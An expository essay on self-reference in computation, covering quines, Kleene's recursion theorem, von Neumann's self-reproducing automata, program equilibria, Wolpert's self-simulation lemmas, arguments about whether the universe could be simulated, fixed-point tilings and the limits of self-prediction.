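Let A be the reasoner's program and A′ a shorter program that always does the same thing. The world can be a program W(A′), which contains the text of A′ but not the text of A. A′ can't contain W(A′), because no finite text contains a longer one. But A can contain W(A′), in which case the reasoner's program is longer than the program of the world it is part of.

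For a heating controller, for example, A′ could be the rule "heat whenever the temperature is below 18 degrees". W(A′) is then a program that simulates the house, the weather and a controller that follows this rule. A is a much longer program that stores W(A′), uses it to work out when heating is worthwhile, and always reaches the same decision as A′ would. When A controls the heating, the house behaves exactly as W(A′) predicts, so A contains an exact model of the house's behavior, including A's own decisions. A needn't know from the start that it is equivalent to A′, although discovering this would help it see which events in the model depend on its choices.

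The model is exact only about behavior. It omits the contents of A's memory, which differ from those of a controller running A′. If the world's state includes every bit of that memory, then replacing A with A′ changes the world, and W(A′) describes a different one. Nesov's example refutes the general claim that a part cannot contain an exact model of the whole, but it does not refute Demski and Garrabrant's remark about an agent's head, which concerns a model "in every detail".

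### Knowing the law without its consequences

Demski and Garrabrant allow for a small agent that knows the true physics and the initial conditions, but this agent still has to work out what follows from them. *Embedded World-Models*, the chapter on this problem in their survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, points out that knowing a law without its consequences is not knowledge in the usual Bayesian sense, in which an agent who believes something also believes everything that follows from it.

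Suppose a reasoner has the 29 bits and wants the color of rule 30's center cell at step one million. Computing this directly takes on the order of a trillion cell updates and, at the widest point, working memory for about a million cells. A reasoner with a thousand bits of memory could store the model but not run it this way. *Introducing the Computable Universe* (2012) raises the same difficulty for our universe, arguing that a computer able to simulate it would have to be as large as the universe and use as much energy.

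Our universe may not have a short description. *Introducing the Computable Universe* names Wolfram and the computing pioneer Konrad Zuse among those who expect one much shorter than the universe, and Lloyd and the physicist David Deutsch among those who do not. Schmidhuber also expects one. He notes that even a record of random quantum events can be compressed when some outcomes are likelier than others, because a program can use short codes for the likely ones. He also argues that a short program probably produced our history. If someone picked a program by typing symbols at random, short programs would be far likelier to turn up than long ones, so the shortest programs that produce our history so far would account for most of the probability. This argument holds only if random typing is a fair model of how universes come about, and there is no independent evidence that it is.

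Even if a world has a short description, no general method can find the shortest one. If some program could find the shortest description of any string, a second program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one whose shortest description exceeds a billion bits. But the second program consists of little more than the first program and the number one billion, so it would describe that string in far fewer than a billion bits, a contradiction. Schmidhuber concludes that physicists cannot expect to find the most compact description of our universe.

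They could still find a short one by luck or insight, as someone might guess rule 30 from a few of its rows. But they couldn't be sure it was right. As Hutter points out, for any model that fits all past observations, there is another that fits them equally well but starts making different predictions at some later date.

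## Programs that contain their own code

A program's code is often much shorter than a record of everything in its memory, so the code should be the easiest part of a self-model to fit inside a reasoner. But even this can seem impossible, because the code a program contains would have to contain the code too, and so on, like Royce's maps within maps of England. Royce's series could go on forever because he imagined ground with endless detail, but a program is a finite text.

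*Computer Viruses* (Gladychev, 2019) shows how the direct way to write a program that returns its own text fails. Suppose a programmer writes "set x to …; return x", where the dots stand for the text of the whole program. That text includes "set x to …", so replacing the dots with it inserts new dots that also need replacing. A complete copy of the program would be as long as the program itself, which leaves no room for the other instructions.

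But a program can store part of its text and rebuild the rest. The same thing is possible in English:

> Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the whole instruction, quotation included. The words outside the quotation marks are an order, and the same words inside them are material for the order to work on. Here is the same idea in the programming language Python:

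```
a = 'print("a =", repr(a)); print(a)'
print("a =", repr(a)); print(a)
```

The first line stores a string under the name `a`. The second line prints that string twice. The first time, it prints `a =` followed by `repr(a)`, which is the string in quotation marks, and this reproduces the first line. The second time, `print(a)` prints the string without quotation marks, which reproduces the second line, so the output is the whole program. This avoids the regress because the string contains only the second line, and the program rebuilds the first by quoting the string.

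A program that prints its own code without reading it from outside is a quine. Douglas Hofstadter coined the name in 1979 in honor of the philosopher W. V. Quine. A small change makes a quine more useful, by having it keep its text for further work instead of printing it:

```
a = 'me = "a = " + repr(a) + chr(10) + a; print(len(me))'
me = "a = " + repr(a) + chr(10) + a; print(len(me))
```

In Python, `+` joins strings and `chr(10)` is a line break. When the computer reaches the last instruction, `me` holds the program's complete text. The program then prints the text's length, 109 characters. A programmer could replace `print(len(me))` with any other task, such as printing the text backwards, as long as they make the same change in both lines.

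### Kleene's theorem

The American logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that this works for every task a program can do. If *p* is a program, let *p*(*x*) stand for its output on the input *x*. Kleene's second recursion theorem states that for every computable function *f* of two inputs, there is a program *e* such that, for every *x*,

*e*(*x*) = *f*(*e*, *x*)

The function *f* specifies what the program does with its own text and its input. For a quine, *f*(*y*, *x*) is *y*, and for the program that measures itself, *f*(*y*, *x*) is the length of *y*. The theorem also covers functions that have no value for some inputs, and *e* runs forever on those inputs.

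The proof relies on another of Kleene's results, the s-m-n theorem. It provides a program *S* that turns a program with two inputs into a program with one by fixing the first input in advance. For any program *p* and value *s*, the output *S*(*p*, *s*) is the text of a new program that satisfies

*S*(*p*, *s*)(*x*) = *p*(*s*, *x*)

*A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (Jones, 2013) writes out such an *S* for a very small programming language. The new program consists of an instruction that sets the first input to *s*, followed by the instructions of *p*. *S* always halts because it only edits text and never runs *p*.

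Now take any computable *f* and define a new function *g*(*y*, *x*) = *f*(*S*(*y*, *y*), *x*). To calculate *g*, a computer takes the program *y*, fixes *y*'s own text as its first input, and hands the resulting program to *f*. Both *S* and *f* are computable, so *g* is too, and some program *p* calculates it. Let *e* be *S*(*p*, *p*). Then

*e*(*x*) = *S*(*p*, *p*)(*x*) = *p*(*p*, *x*) = *f*(*S*(*p*, *p*), *x*) = *f*(*e*, *x*)

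The first and last steps use the definition of *e*, the second uses the s-m-n theorem, and the third holds because *p* computes *g*. The program *p* does the same job as the stored string in the quine. Its text occurs twice in *e*, once as instructions and once as their input.

The proof also shows how to construct *e*. Kavvos (2017), in *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion*, notes that a program can carry out the whole construction, taking a program for *f* and returning *e*. Jones points out that Kleene had in effect built a self-reproducing program before there were computers to run it on.

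### Rogers's version

Many textbooks state the theorem in a form that the logician Hartley Rogers made popular. Let *F* be a computable function that turns every program into a program. Then there is a program *e* that gives the same output as *F*(*e*) on every input.

Kavvos derives Rogers's theorem from Kleene's in a few lines. Let *f*(*y*, *x*) be the output of the program *F*(*y*) on *x*. A universal machine can calculate *f* by working out *F*(*y*) and then running it. Kleene's theorem then provides a program *e* that always gives the same output on *x* as *F*(*e*). Kleene's theorem can also be derived from Rogers's. If *p* calculates *f*, let *F*(*y*) be *S*(*p*, *y*). Rogers's theorem provides an *e* that behaves like *S*(*p*, *e*), so *e*(*x*) = *p*(*e*, *x*) = *f*(*e*, *x*).

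Kleene's theorem still differs from Rogers's in that it gives a program its own text to work with. Rogers's theorem implies that no mechanical method of rewriting programs changes the behavior of every program. Its *e* is a fixed point only in a loose sense, because *e* and *F*(*e*) are usually different texts that behave alike. The shared behavior may also be useless. For example, *F* might rewrite each program so that it adds 1 to whatever number it would have produced. No number equals itself plus 1, so *e* never produces a number and may run forever.

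Ordinary programming languages have both a universal program and an *S*, so each theorem implies the other in those languages. Kavvos cites Riccardi's 1980 result that some artificial languages have fixed points of Rogers's kind but not of Kleene's.

### The cost in length and time

In the program that measures itself, the task `print(len(me))` appears in both lines. A task of *L* characters makes the program 2*L* + 81 characters long, so a long program would roughly double in length. Kleene's construction has the same drawback. Jones finds that the finished program contains two copies each of the original instructions and the instructions of *S*.

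A universal machine removes the doubling, because it can run a task that the program has stored as a string:

```
t = 'print(len(me))'
a = 'me = "t = " + repr(t) + chr(10) + "a = " + repr(a) + chr(10) + a; exec(t)'
me = "t = " + repr(t) + chr(10) + "a = " + repr(a) + chr(10) + a; exec(t)
```

The instruction `exec(t)` makes Python run the string `t` as a program. The task now appears only once, and the length is *L* + 160, plus any extra marks the task needs inside quotation marks. This version is longer for short tasks, but a program of a million characters would grow by only 160. Access to its own code therefore adds a fixed length to a program of any size. The computer also needs enough working memory for `me`, which is as long as the program.

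The added running time varies more. Jones ran Kleene-style constructions in a language whose only data are strings of two symbols. Even for a small original program, the finished program needed between 20,000 and 40,000 steps to assemble its own text before it read its input. In a language that can point to stored text instead of copying it, the assembly took the same number of steps for programs of any length.

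A program that calls itself by running its own code can be very slow. The factorial of *n* is *n* times the factorial of *n* − 1, so a program can calculate it by running its own code on *n* − 1. Kleene's theorem makes this possible even in a language with no instruction for self-calls, such as the language of Turing machines. But when Jones and three colleagues tried it in 1989, each call ran a universal program inside another universal program, and the time grew exponentially with *n*. They made the time linear by adding to the language a symbol whose value is always the text of the running program.

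### Von Neumann's tape

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann reached the same design for physical machines. He wanted to know how a machine could build another as complex as itself. Manufactured machines usually make things simpler than themselves, but living things do not. If the machine works from a plan, and the plan is part of the machine, it seems the plan must contain a plan of itself. His solution appeared after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966), which his colleague Arthur Burks edited and completed.

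The design has three working parts and a tape. The first part, a universal constructor, can build any machine from a description. In *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, Pesavento describes how this works in a field of cells. The constructor reads a description from the tape, sets blank cells to form the described machine, and then activates it. The second part copies tapes without interpreting them, and the third controls the other two. The tape describes all three parts but not itself.

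When the machine reproduces, the controller first has the copier duplicate the tape. It then has the constructor read the description and build a new constructor, copier and controller. Finally, it attaches the duplicate tape to the new machine and releases it. The new machine is a complete copy of the original, including the tape, so it can reproduce too.

*From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, explains that using the tape in two ways prevents an endless regress of descriptions. The tape corresponds to the string `a` in the quine. Building the new machine corresponds to printing the string without quotation marks, and copying the tape corresponds to printing it with them. Living cells also use their DNA in both ways, copying it when they divide and translating parts of it into proteins.

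According to the lecture *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, von Neumann knew of simpler ways for a machine to copy itself, but he wanted a machine whose descendants could evolve. If the tape also describes an extra device, a random change to that part of the description gives the offspring a different device, and the copied tape passes the change on to later generations. Random changes to the description of the constructor, copier or controller usually leave the offspring unable to reproduce.

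Von Neumann's machine is part of the world in which it builds, and its tape describes every cell of its working parts. This doesn't conflict with the pigeonhole argument or with Breuer's theorem, because the tape describes those parts only at rest, before the machine starts work. It doesn't record how the cells' states change while the machine runs, and it leaves out the rest of the world.

### Programs that recognize themselves

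Kleene's theorem is also used in the theory of computer viruses. Gladychev considers a function *f* that takes a text *y* and all the files on a computer, and returns the same files with every program replaced by *y*. The theorem implies that some program *e* replaces every program with *e*. Real viruses don't need this construction, because a program can usually read its own file. The theorem shows that self-copying code would be possible even on a computer without files, as long as the computer could run every program.

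Jones gives another simple example, a program that outputs 1 if its input is its own text and 0 otherwise. Programs like this can solve the prisoner's dilemma, a problem in game theory in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns more points whatever the other player does, so two players who choose once and independently will both defect.

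Now suppose the players submit programs instead of choices, and each program receives the other's text. Both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the other text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The programs cooperate, and each player gets 3 points. A player who switched to any other program would face a defector and get at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. Game theorists call this a program equilibrium. In *Program equilibrium* (2011), van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge credit the idea to Howard in 1988 and a fuller formal treatment to Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004. Tennenholtz also proved that the payoffs possible in a program equilibrium are exactly those that the game allows and that give each player at least as much as that player could secure against any opponent.

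Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call equilibria that rely on comparing program texts "very brittle". If one player adds a blank space to their program, the texts differ and both programs defect, even though they would otherwise behave identically. They study programs that run their opponents instead, and so can treat opponents that behave the same way alike.

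Two such programs could go on simulating each other forever, but a little randomness prevents this. One simple program cooperates outright one time in twenty. Otherwise it runs the opponent with this program's code as input and copies the opponent's choice. When two copies of this program play each other, the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates outright, and all the programs before it copy that choice. On average, 20 programs start before the chain ends. An opponent that always defects gets 5 points one time in twenty and 1 point otherwise, for an average of 1.2, well below the 3 it would get by cooperating. The program can give the opponent its own code only because it has that code as data, which Kleene's theorem guarantees.

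### Having the code and knowing what it will do

A program that has its own code may still be unable to tell what the code will do. If the self-measuring program's task were to calculate rule 30's center cell at step one million, the program would have its full text almost at once but would still have to do that long calculation to find its own output.

A program cannot always find out what it does by running `me`. If the task is `exec(me)`, the program assembles its text and runs it, and this second run does the same, and so on without reaching a result. (In practice, Python soon stops with an error.) Jones also discusses this case, in which *f*(*y*, *x*) is the output of *y* on *x*. Kleene's theorem then guarantees only that *e*(*x*) = *e*(*x*), which is true of every program, and Kleene's construction produces a program that loops forever. More computing power would not solve the problem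 in general, because of the halting problem.

A program can still simulate itself for a limited number of steps. In the July 2026 preprint *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang use Rogers's theorem to construct programs that simulate their own code up to a time limit, evaluate the result and output a modified version of themselves. They prove that such a program can turn into any other program through a finite series of modifications, but that no program can always decide whether a modification is an improvement. The first proof uses an evaluator that accepts every change, so it does not show that the modifications are improvements. They also conjecture that AI systems such as language models can keep improving themselves only if they can simulate their own operation in this way. They do not prove that the result applies to language models, and they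 write that the available evidence does not show that current models meet the condition.

Kleene's theorem also does not explain how a reasoner could find out what its code is. In all these constructions, the programmer or the recipe puts the right string into the program from the start. If someone adds a comment, which Python ignores, to the end of the second line of the self-measuring program, the program becomes longer than 109 characters. It still prints 109, because the string still describes the old version. The text in `me` contains nothing about Python or the computer, although the program's behavior depends on both. Von Neumann's tape describes the machine's whole body, but it too leaves out the laws that the cells follow.

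Human beings aren't given a correct description of how they are built, so they have to learn about their brains by observation, and they can get it wrong. A program that reads its own file is also making an observation, which is wrong if the file has changed since the computer loaded it. A program that uses a built-in string avoids this error because it doesn't observe its code, but that also means it doesn't check the string. The self-measuring program puts the same text into `me` with or without the added comment, and it can't determine from `me` alone whether that text is still correct.

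## Computers that simulate the universe they are in

A program that has its own code can run that code, at least for a limited number of steps. If it also had the laws of its world and the starting state of everything outside the computer, it might be capable of self-simulation, which means calculating the state of the whole world, including itself.

*Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (Neukart, Indset and colleagues, 2022) uses the regress objection to argue that it is logically impossible for a computer to exactly simulate the universe it is in. The simulation would have to include the computer that runs it. That simulated computer would have to run the same simulation, which would include another computer, and so on without end, so the real computer would run out of memory and processing power.

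Neukart and colleagues also argue from timing. If the computer finishes calculating the noon state of the universe at 11:50 and then starts its next task, its memory will have changed by noon, and its prediction about itself will be wrong. This argument has a gap, because starting the next task is also an event in the universe, so an exact simulation would have included it. They conclude that an exact simulation could keep pace with the universe but never run ahead of it. The best-developed theory of self-simulation rules out even keeping pace, for a different reason, but allows an exact simulation that lags behind.

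### A finite environment and an endless memory

That theory comes from Wolpert's *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis* (2024). A journal version followed as *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (2025), and Wolpert revised the original again in March 2026.

His world has two parts. The environment, *W*, has a fixed, finite number of possible states. The computer, *N*, has a memory that holds a finite string of bits at any moment but can grow by any finite amount, as often as necessary. Anyone who operates the computer belongs to the environment. Time passes in ticks, and the law is a function *g*. If the environment starts in state *w* and the memory in state *n*, *g*(*t*, *w*, *n*) is the state of the whole world at tick *t*.

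Wolpert assumes that *g* is computable and that this world can run any program. The second assumption means that, for every program and every input on which it halts, there is some way to start the world so that the computer's memory eventually holds the right output.

By Wolpert's definition, one world simulates another if its computer can take any starting state of the other world and any tick, produce a complete description of that world's state at that tick, and then halt with only that description in memory. This is easy when the two worlds are different. The other world's law is computable, so some program calculates it, and a computer that can run any program can run that one. Wolpert calls this the simulation lemma.

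Simulating a world from within it is harder because the program needs the starting state of the memory, and the memory contains the program. The programmer therefore needs a starting memory that specifies itself, and the simulation lemma does not guarantee that one exists.

### The self-simulation lemma

Kleene's recursion theorem supplies it. The proof needs a slightly stronger form of the second assumption, in which the memory starts with only the program and the environment's starting state serves as the input. Wolpert states this for inputs of every length, which a finite environment could not hold, but the proof uses only inputs that are states of the environment. Wolpert gives the example of a laptop. Someone loads a program, feeds in a description of everything outside the laptop, including themselves, then isolates the laptop and lets it run.

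Choose a tick *t*, and define

*f*(*y*, *x*) = *g*(*t*, *x*, *y*)

This is the state of the whole world at tick *t* if it starts with the program *y* in memory and the environment in state *x*. Since *g* is computable, *f* is too. Kleene's theorem then provides a program *e* such that, for every *x*,

*e*(*x*) = *f*(*e*, *x*) = *g*(*t*, *x*, *e*)

If the world starts with *e* in memory and the environment in state *x*, the second assumption implies that the computer eventually halts with *e*(*x*) in memory. *e*(*x*) equals *g*(*t*, *x*, *e*), which is the state at tick *t* of a world that started this way. The computer has therefore calculated the state of its own world, including the computer itself.

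The same program works for every starting state of the environment, but for only one value of *t*, which is built into *f*. Another program can take any *t* and produce the right *e*. Kleene's theorem only gives the program a correct copy of what was in memory at the start, and the program does the rest by ordinary simulation.

The regress is harmless because each simulated computer has had less time to run than the one that simulates it. Suppose the computer needs ten ticks to simulate one tick of the world. At tick 10,000, it reaches tick 1,000 of its simulation. Only 1,000 ticks have passed in the simulated world, so the simulated computer has reached tick 100 of its own simulation. The computer inside that simulation has reached tick 10, the next has reached tick 1, and the one after that has not completed its first tick. A step-by-step calculation that stops at a given tick contains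 only finitely many copies, although Wolpert writes of an infinite regress of them.

The example also counters an argument that Wolpert cites from the physicist Sean Carroll. Carroll argues that in a chain of simulations within simulations, each level must be computationally weaker than the one above it, until some level is too weak to simulate anything. In a self-simulation, computers at every level can run the same programs, though the deeper ones run them more slowly.

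### Why the answer comes late

Wolpert also proves that a self-simulating computer can never finish by the tick whose state it is calculating. Suppose it did finish at or before tick *t*. By the definition of simulation, it halts with the description in memory, so the description is still there at tick *t*. Let *m* be the contents of the memory at that tick and *w* the state of the environment. The description covers the whole world, so it must list both. Therefore

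*m* = ⟨*w*, *m*⟩

where the angle brackets stand for a code that combines two pieces of text into one. If the environment has five bits, the code could simply write those five bits followed by *m*. Then *m* would be five bits longer than itself, which is impossible. So the computer must finish after tick *t*.

This delay lemma requires the environment to have at least two possible states, since otherwise there would be nothing to add to *m*. It also requires the code for a pair to be strictly longer than *m*. Wolpert states only the weaker condition that the code never gets shorter when it has more to encode, but ordinary codes like the five-bit one meet the stronger condition. The lemma does not require programs for later ticks to take longer. The program for tick 1,000 may take less time than the program for tick 999, as long as each finishes after its own tick.

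The proof also depends on the computer writing the description out in full. Wolpert considers whether it could instead store a short program that generates the description, and objects that unpacking such a program would never end. That is true if the program has to unpack copies of its own output repeatedly, but a quine prints a finite text that includes its own code. Suppose the environment is always 10110. Well before tick *t*, the computer could store a program that prints "the environment is 10110 and the memory contains", followed by the program's own text. The computer could then halt. A reader outside the world who ran this program would get an exact description of everything in the world at tick *t* except the processor, and the program could also print that the processor has halted. This doesn't contradict the delay lemma, because the memory contains a program that generates the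 description, not the description itself. If the environment did change, the computer would also have to work out the environment's state at tick *t* before that tick arrived.

### Cheating and nested self-simulation

Some computers meet Wolpert's definition in ways he calls cheating. In one of his examples, the memory stays blank until tick *t*, and then the computer copies the state of the environment into it. The copy correctly describes the world at tick *t*, because the memory was blank at that tick and there was nothing to describe except the environment. The computer gets this description by observing the world, without simulating anything.

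To exclude this, Wolpert adds a condition he calls shielding, which means that nothing in the environment can affect the computer after some early tick. A shielded computer can still do what Wolpert considers a milder form of cheating. It can store the starting state of the environment, only count until tick *t*, and then calculate what the environment was like at that tick. Its own state at tick *t* is easy to describe because it had only been counting.

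In his last example, the computer works the whole time. It stores the starting state of the environment and then repeatedly calculates the state of the whole world at an earlier tick. The table shows a possible run with a five-bit environment under the ring law, which shifts every bit one place at each tick. The letters stand for conditions of the processor, and the tick numbers are only illustrative.

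| Tick | Memory | Processor | Environment | What the memory describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10110 | A | 10101 | The environment at tick 0 |
| 19 | 10110 A 10101 | B | 01101 | The whole world at tick 7 |
| 36 | 10110 A 10101 B 01101 | C | 01011 | The whole world at tick 19 |
| 58 | 10110 A 10101 B 01101 C 01011 | D | 11010 | The whole world at tick 36 |

At tick 7 the memory held 10110, the processor was in condition A and the environment was 10101. At tick 19 the memory contains these three items in that order. The computer never has to copy its old memory, because it leaves the old contents in place as their own record. At each stage it adds only the condition of the processor and the state of the environment at the end of the previous stage. Wolpert calls this nested self-simulation.

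The computer needs the running time of each stage because it must advance the environment by that many ticks. This example has no clock, so the program has to contain or calculate its own running times. The program also skips most of the world's history. The table describes ticks 7, 19 and 36 but none between them.

The gaps can grow quickly. The five-bit environment repeats every five ticks, so its state at any time is easy to work out. But if the computer had to simulate its environment tick by tick, and each tick took ten ticks to calculate, each stage would last at least ten times as long as the one before. A computer that finished its first stage at tick 7 would finish the next three no earlier than ticks 77, 777 and 7,777. Wolpert leaves open how many moments of its own history a computer could describe in this way, and how short the delay could be.

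### How far the lemma reaches

Wolpert's self-simulation lemma refutes the general claim that a computer cannot exactly simulate a world that contains it. But the lemma assumes that the computer has unlimited memory and that its environment is finite and never grows. This reverses the situation of Demski and Garrabrant's Emmy, who is small and lives in a large world.

The computer needs this extra memory because a description of the world at tick *t* includes everything in memory at that tick, plus the environment. A computer with a fixed memory of *m* bits would need more than *m* bits to write out that description, unless some of the memory was blank and it could leave that part out. Nested self-simulation uses more memory at every stage, so a computer inside our horizon would eventually have to stop, since by Lloyd's estimate that region can hold at most about 10¹²⁰ bits.

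The computer is also given the starting state of the environment, which a real reasoner would have to measure. Breuer's theorem does not rule out this measurement, because the computer is not part of the environment that it measures. The lemma is also consistent with the result that an observer under a reversible law cannot distinguish all past states of its world, because the programmer fixes the starting memory and only the environment's starting state can vary.

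Wolpert sketches how part of our universe might fit his definitions. He takes a region with infinitely many accessible degrees of freedom, isolates it, and divides its possible conditions into classical bins, ignoring differences within each bin. He assumes the bins follow a deterministic law. Infinite degrees of freedom and determinism are both demanding assumptions. If Bekenstein's limit holds, a region that can store unlimited information must have unlimited size or energy. Even an exact simulation of the bins omits the differences within each bin.

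Quantum mechanics may be another obstacle to self-simulation. The no-cloning theorem implies that no device can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state, but Wolpert's laptop begins by copying the state of its surroundings. He asks whether this rules out self-simulation at the quantum level in our universe, and leaves the question open.

He also argues that if the assumptions hold for our universe, we might be in a simulation that we ourselves are running, and it would be meaningless to ask which copy is really us. The lemma doesn't prove this much, because it guarantees only that the memory ends up with a correct description of one moment. A program could produce that description by a shortcut that skips most of what the people in the environment did. Whether a program that followed their lives step by step would contain people is a separate philosophical question.

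### Does undecidability rule out simulation?

Another objection would apply even to a computer with unlimited memory outside the universe. Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) argue in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* that no algorithm can reproduce all of physics, and that the universe therefore cannot be a simulation.

Faizal and colleagues treat a final theory of quantum gravity as a formal system, a finite list of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving consequences. They assume that it meets the conditions of Gödel's theorem, so some true statements in its language have no proof. They claim that these unprovable truths include physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole. They add a "truth predicate" to the theory, a list of truths that no program could generate, and propose that nature uses it. A simulation would follow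 only the mechanical rules, so it would miss these truths.

They also cite Gregory Chaitin's work on Kolmogorov complexity, but they state his theorem too strongly. They say that a formal system cannot decide any statement whose complexity exceeds a certain limit. Chaitin's theorem applies only to statements that a particular string has a complexity above the limit. If *s* is a string of a billion random digits, the statement "*s* = *s*" is extremely complex, but its proof is trivial.

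In *Provability vs. Execution*, a short comment written as a personal project, Redden (2025) replies that they confuse what a system can prove with what it can do. His example is John Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton in which each cell of a square grid is alive or dead. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbors, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. The game can run any program from a suitable starting pattern, so no general method can determine whether a given pattern will ever settle down. But a computer can always calculate the next generation by counting each cell's live neighbors. The undecidable question is about the pattern's whole infinite future, and calculating the next generation doesn't require answering it.

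Wolpert's worlds can simulate themselves even though they can run any program and therefore contain undecidable questions about which programs will ever halt. This shows more strongly that Gödel's theorem alone cannot rule out simulation, even from inside the simulated world. As Redden argues, undecidability would prevent simulation only if the laws of nature had to solve an undecidable problem to get from one state to the next, and nobody has evidence of a physical process that does this.

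Faizal and colleagues offer some physical examples. No algorithm can decide for every quantum system of a certain kind whether there is a gap between its lowest energy level and the next, or whether a given many-body system will settle into thermal equilibrium. But these theorems concern infinite families of idealized systems, and the result about energy gaps concerns systems of unlimited size. A real piece of material behaves in only one way, and its behavior doesn't solve the general problem.

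A later defense of the argument, *Reply to “Discussion on the Faizal-Krauss-Shabir-Marino Argument”*, presents it as an extension of an idea by the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose. They argued that human minds are not machines, because human mathematicians can recognize truths that no formal system could prove. The reply extends this claim to reality itself, arguing that the physical world will contain some non-algorithmic truths. If that were so, *g* would not be computable and Wolpert's lemmas would not apply. But Redden says this premise needs evidence, and Gödel's theorem does not provide it.

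### Tilings that carry their own rule

Wolpert's lemma proves that a suitable program exists but does not lay out a world cell by cell. *Fixed Point and Aperiodic Tilings* (Durand, Romashchenko and Shen, 2008) gives a more concrete construction made of square tiles, although its regions contain the rule of their world and not its state. Each tile has a color on each side. Two tiles may touch only if their touching sides have the same color, and tiles may not be rotated. A tile set is a finite list of allowed tiles, with an unlimited supply of each. The matching rule is the law of this world, and a complete covering of the infinite plane is one possible world.

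Matching colors can force tiles to carry out a computation. If each row of tiles represents the complete configuration of a Turing machine at one step, and a row fits above another only if it shows the correct next step, then any correctly tiled region contains a correct run of the machine.

*Quasiperiodicity and non-computability in tilings* (2015) calls a correctly tiled block of *N* by *N* tiles a macro-tile, and the sequence of *N* colors along one of its sides a macro-color. One tile set simulates another if every tiling made from the first splits in exactly one way into macro-tiles that fit together just as the second set's tiles do. A self-similar tile set simulates itself, so its macro-tiles fit together just as its own tiles do.

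*Fixed point theorem and aperiodic tilings* (2010) explains how to build a self-simulating tile set in two steps. The first is to simulate any chosen tile set. A program can represent that set by checking whether four given colors belong to one of its tiles. The builder designs new tiles that form square blocks, called macro-tiles, each containing a Turing machine that runs this program on the block's four macro-colors. If the program rejects them, no correct tiling can contain that block.

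The second step is to make the chosen tile set and the new one the same. The program inside each macro-tile must check the rules for the tiles that make it up, so it needs its own text. As Durand and colleagues explain in *Fixed-point tile sets and their applications* (2009), this text is already on the machine's tape, where the program can read it. The program uses it to check that blocks in the positions that store the program at the next level up carry the correct bits. This is Kleene's construction with tiles in place of strings. The computation fits if the blocks are large enough, because a tile needs only about 2 log₂ *N* bits to record its position in an *N* × *N* block, while the space available for the computation grows much faster.

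Since macro-tiles behave like tiles, they form larger macro-tiles of *N*² by *N*² tiles, which form still larger ones, and so on, so no tiling with this set ever repeats. If a tiling looked the same after being shifted, the shift would move the grid of blocks onto itself, so its distance would be a multiple of *N* tiles. By the same reasoning, the distance would also be a multiple of *N*², *N*³ and every higher power, and only zero is a multiple of them all.

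The macro-tiles grow through the series, so they need no endlessly fine detail, unlike Royce's maps of England, which shrink until they are smaller than an atom. Every macro-tile contains a finite text giving the complete rule for the infinite plane, but no record of which tile lies where. The construction gives a procedure for producing the tile sets, but according to *Fixed Point Constructions in Tilings and Cellular Automata* (2021), a survey of the method, they are so large that working them out exactly is usually impractical.

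## Why no device can predict everything it will do

Wolpert's self-simulating computer always finishes late because a full description of its world is too long to fit in its memory at the moment being described. A one-bit prediction does fit, and can easily be finished early. But if the system being predicted can react to the prediction, every possible prediction may be wrong.

Suppose a lamp has a sensor and a small circuit. At 11:59 a predictor announces either "on" or "off", and at noon the lamp turns on if and only if the announcement was "off". So "off" is wrong because the lamp turns on, and "on" is wrong because it stays off. The predictor fails no matter how much it knows about the circuit or how fast it can calculate. Working out an answer and then announcing the reverse doesn't help, because only the final prediction counts, however many reversals came before it. Lewis and Richardson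 make this point about a similar case in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966).

Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, put such cases into equations. Let *P* be the prediction and *A* the action. The prediction succeeds if *P* = *A*, but the circuit ensures that *A* = not-*P*. Together these give *P* = not-*P*, which has no solution. In general, the action can be any function *f* of the announcement, and a correct announcement has to be a fixed point, with *P* = *f*(*P*). A lamp that receives one of two announcements can follow four different rules:

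| Rule | After "on" | After "off" | Correct announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always on | on | on | "on" |
| Always off | off | off | "off" |
| Same as announced | on | off | either |
| Opposite of announced | off | on | none |

Rummens and Cuypers expect that a system's reaction to a revealed prediction will generally leave no correct prediction. The table doesn't support this, since only one rule in four has that effect. If there were many options instead of two, and every rule were equally likely, about 37 percent of rules would have it. Real systems don't pick their rules at random, so their share could be higher or lower.

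In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael (2019) imagines asking a device whether the answer it is about to display is "no". If it displays "no", the right answer was "yes", and vice versa. A device that has to answer every yes-or-no question on its display therefore cannot predict everything it will do, because some of those questions are about what it will display. If the question is instead whether the answer will be "yes", either answer is right.

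### The halting theorem

A diagonal argument supposes that a complete predictor exists and uses it to build a case that does the opposite of the prediction. The best-known example is Turing's proof that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program eventually stops. A solution would have been very useful. For example, Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. It is easy to write a program that checks these numbers in order and stops at the first exception, so anyone who could tell whether this program halts could settle the conjecture.

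Suppose that `halts` is a program that takes the text of any program and always returns the right answer, True or False. A programmer could then include it in this program:

```
me = "..."    # the program's own text, built as in a quine
if halts(me):
    while True: pass
```

By Kleene's recursion theorem, the program can have its own text as data. If `halts(me)` is True, the program enters the infinite loop on its last line and never halts. If `halts(me)` is False, the program skips the loop and halts. Either way `halts` gives the wrong answer about this program, so no program can always give the right one.

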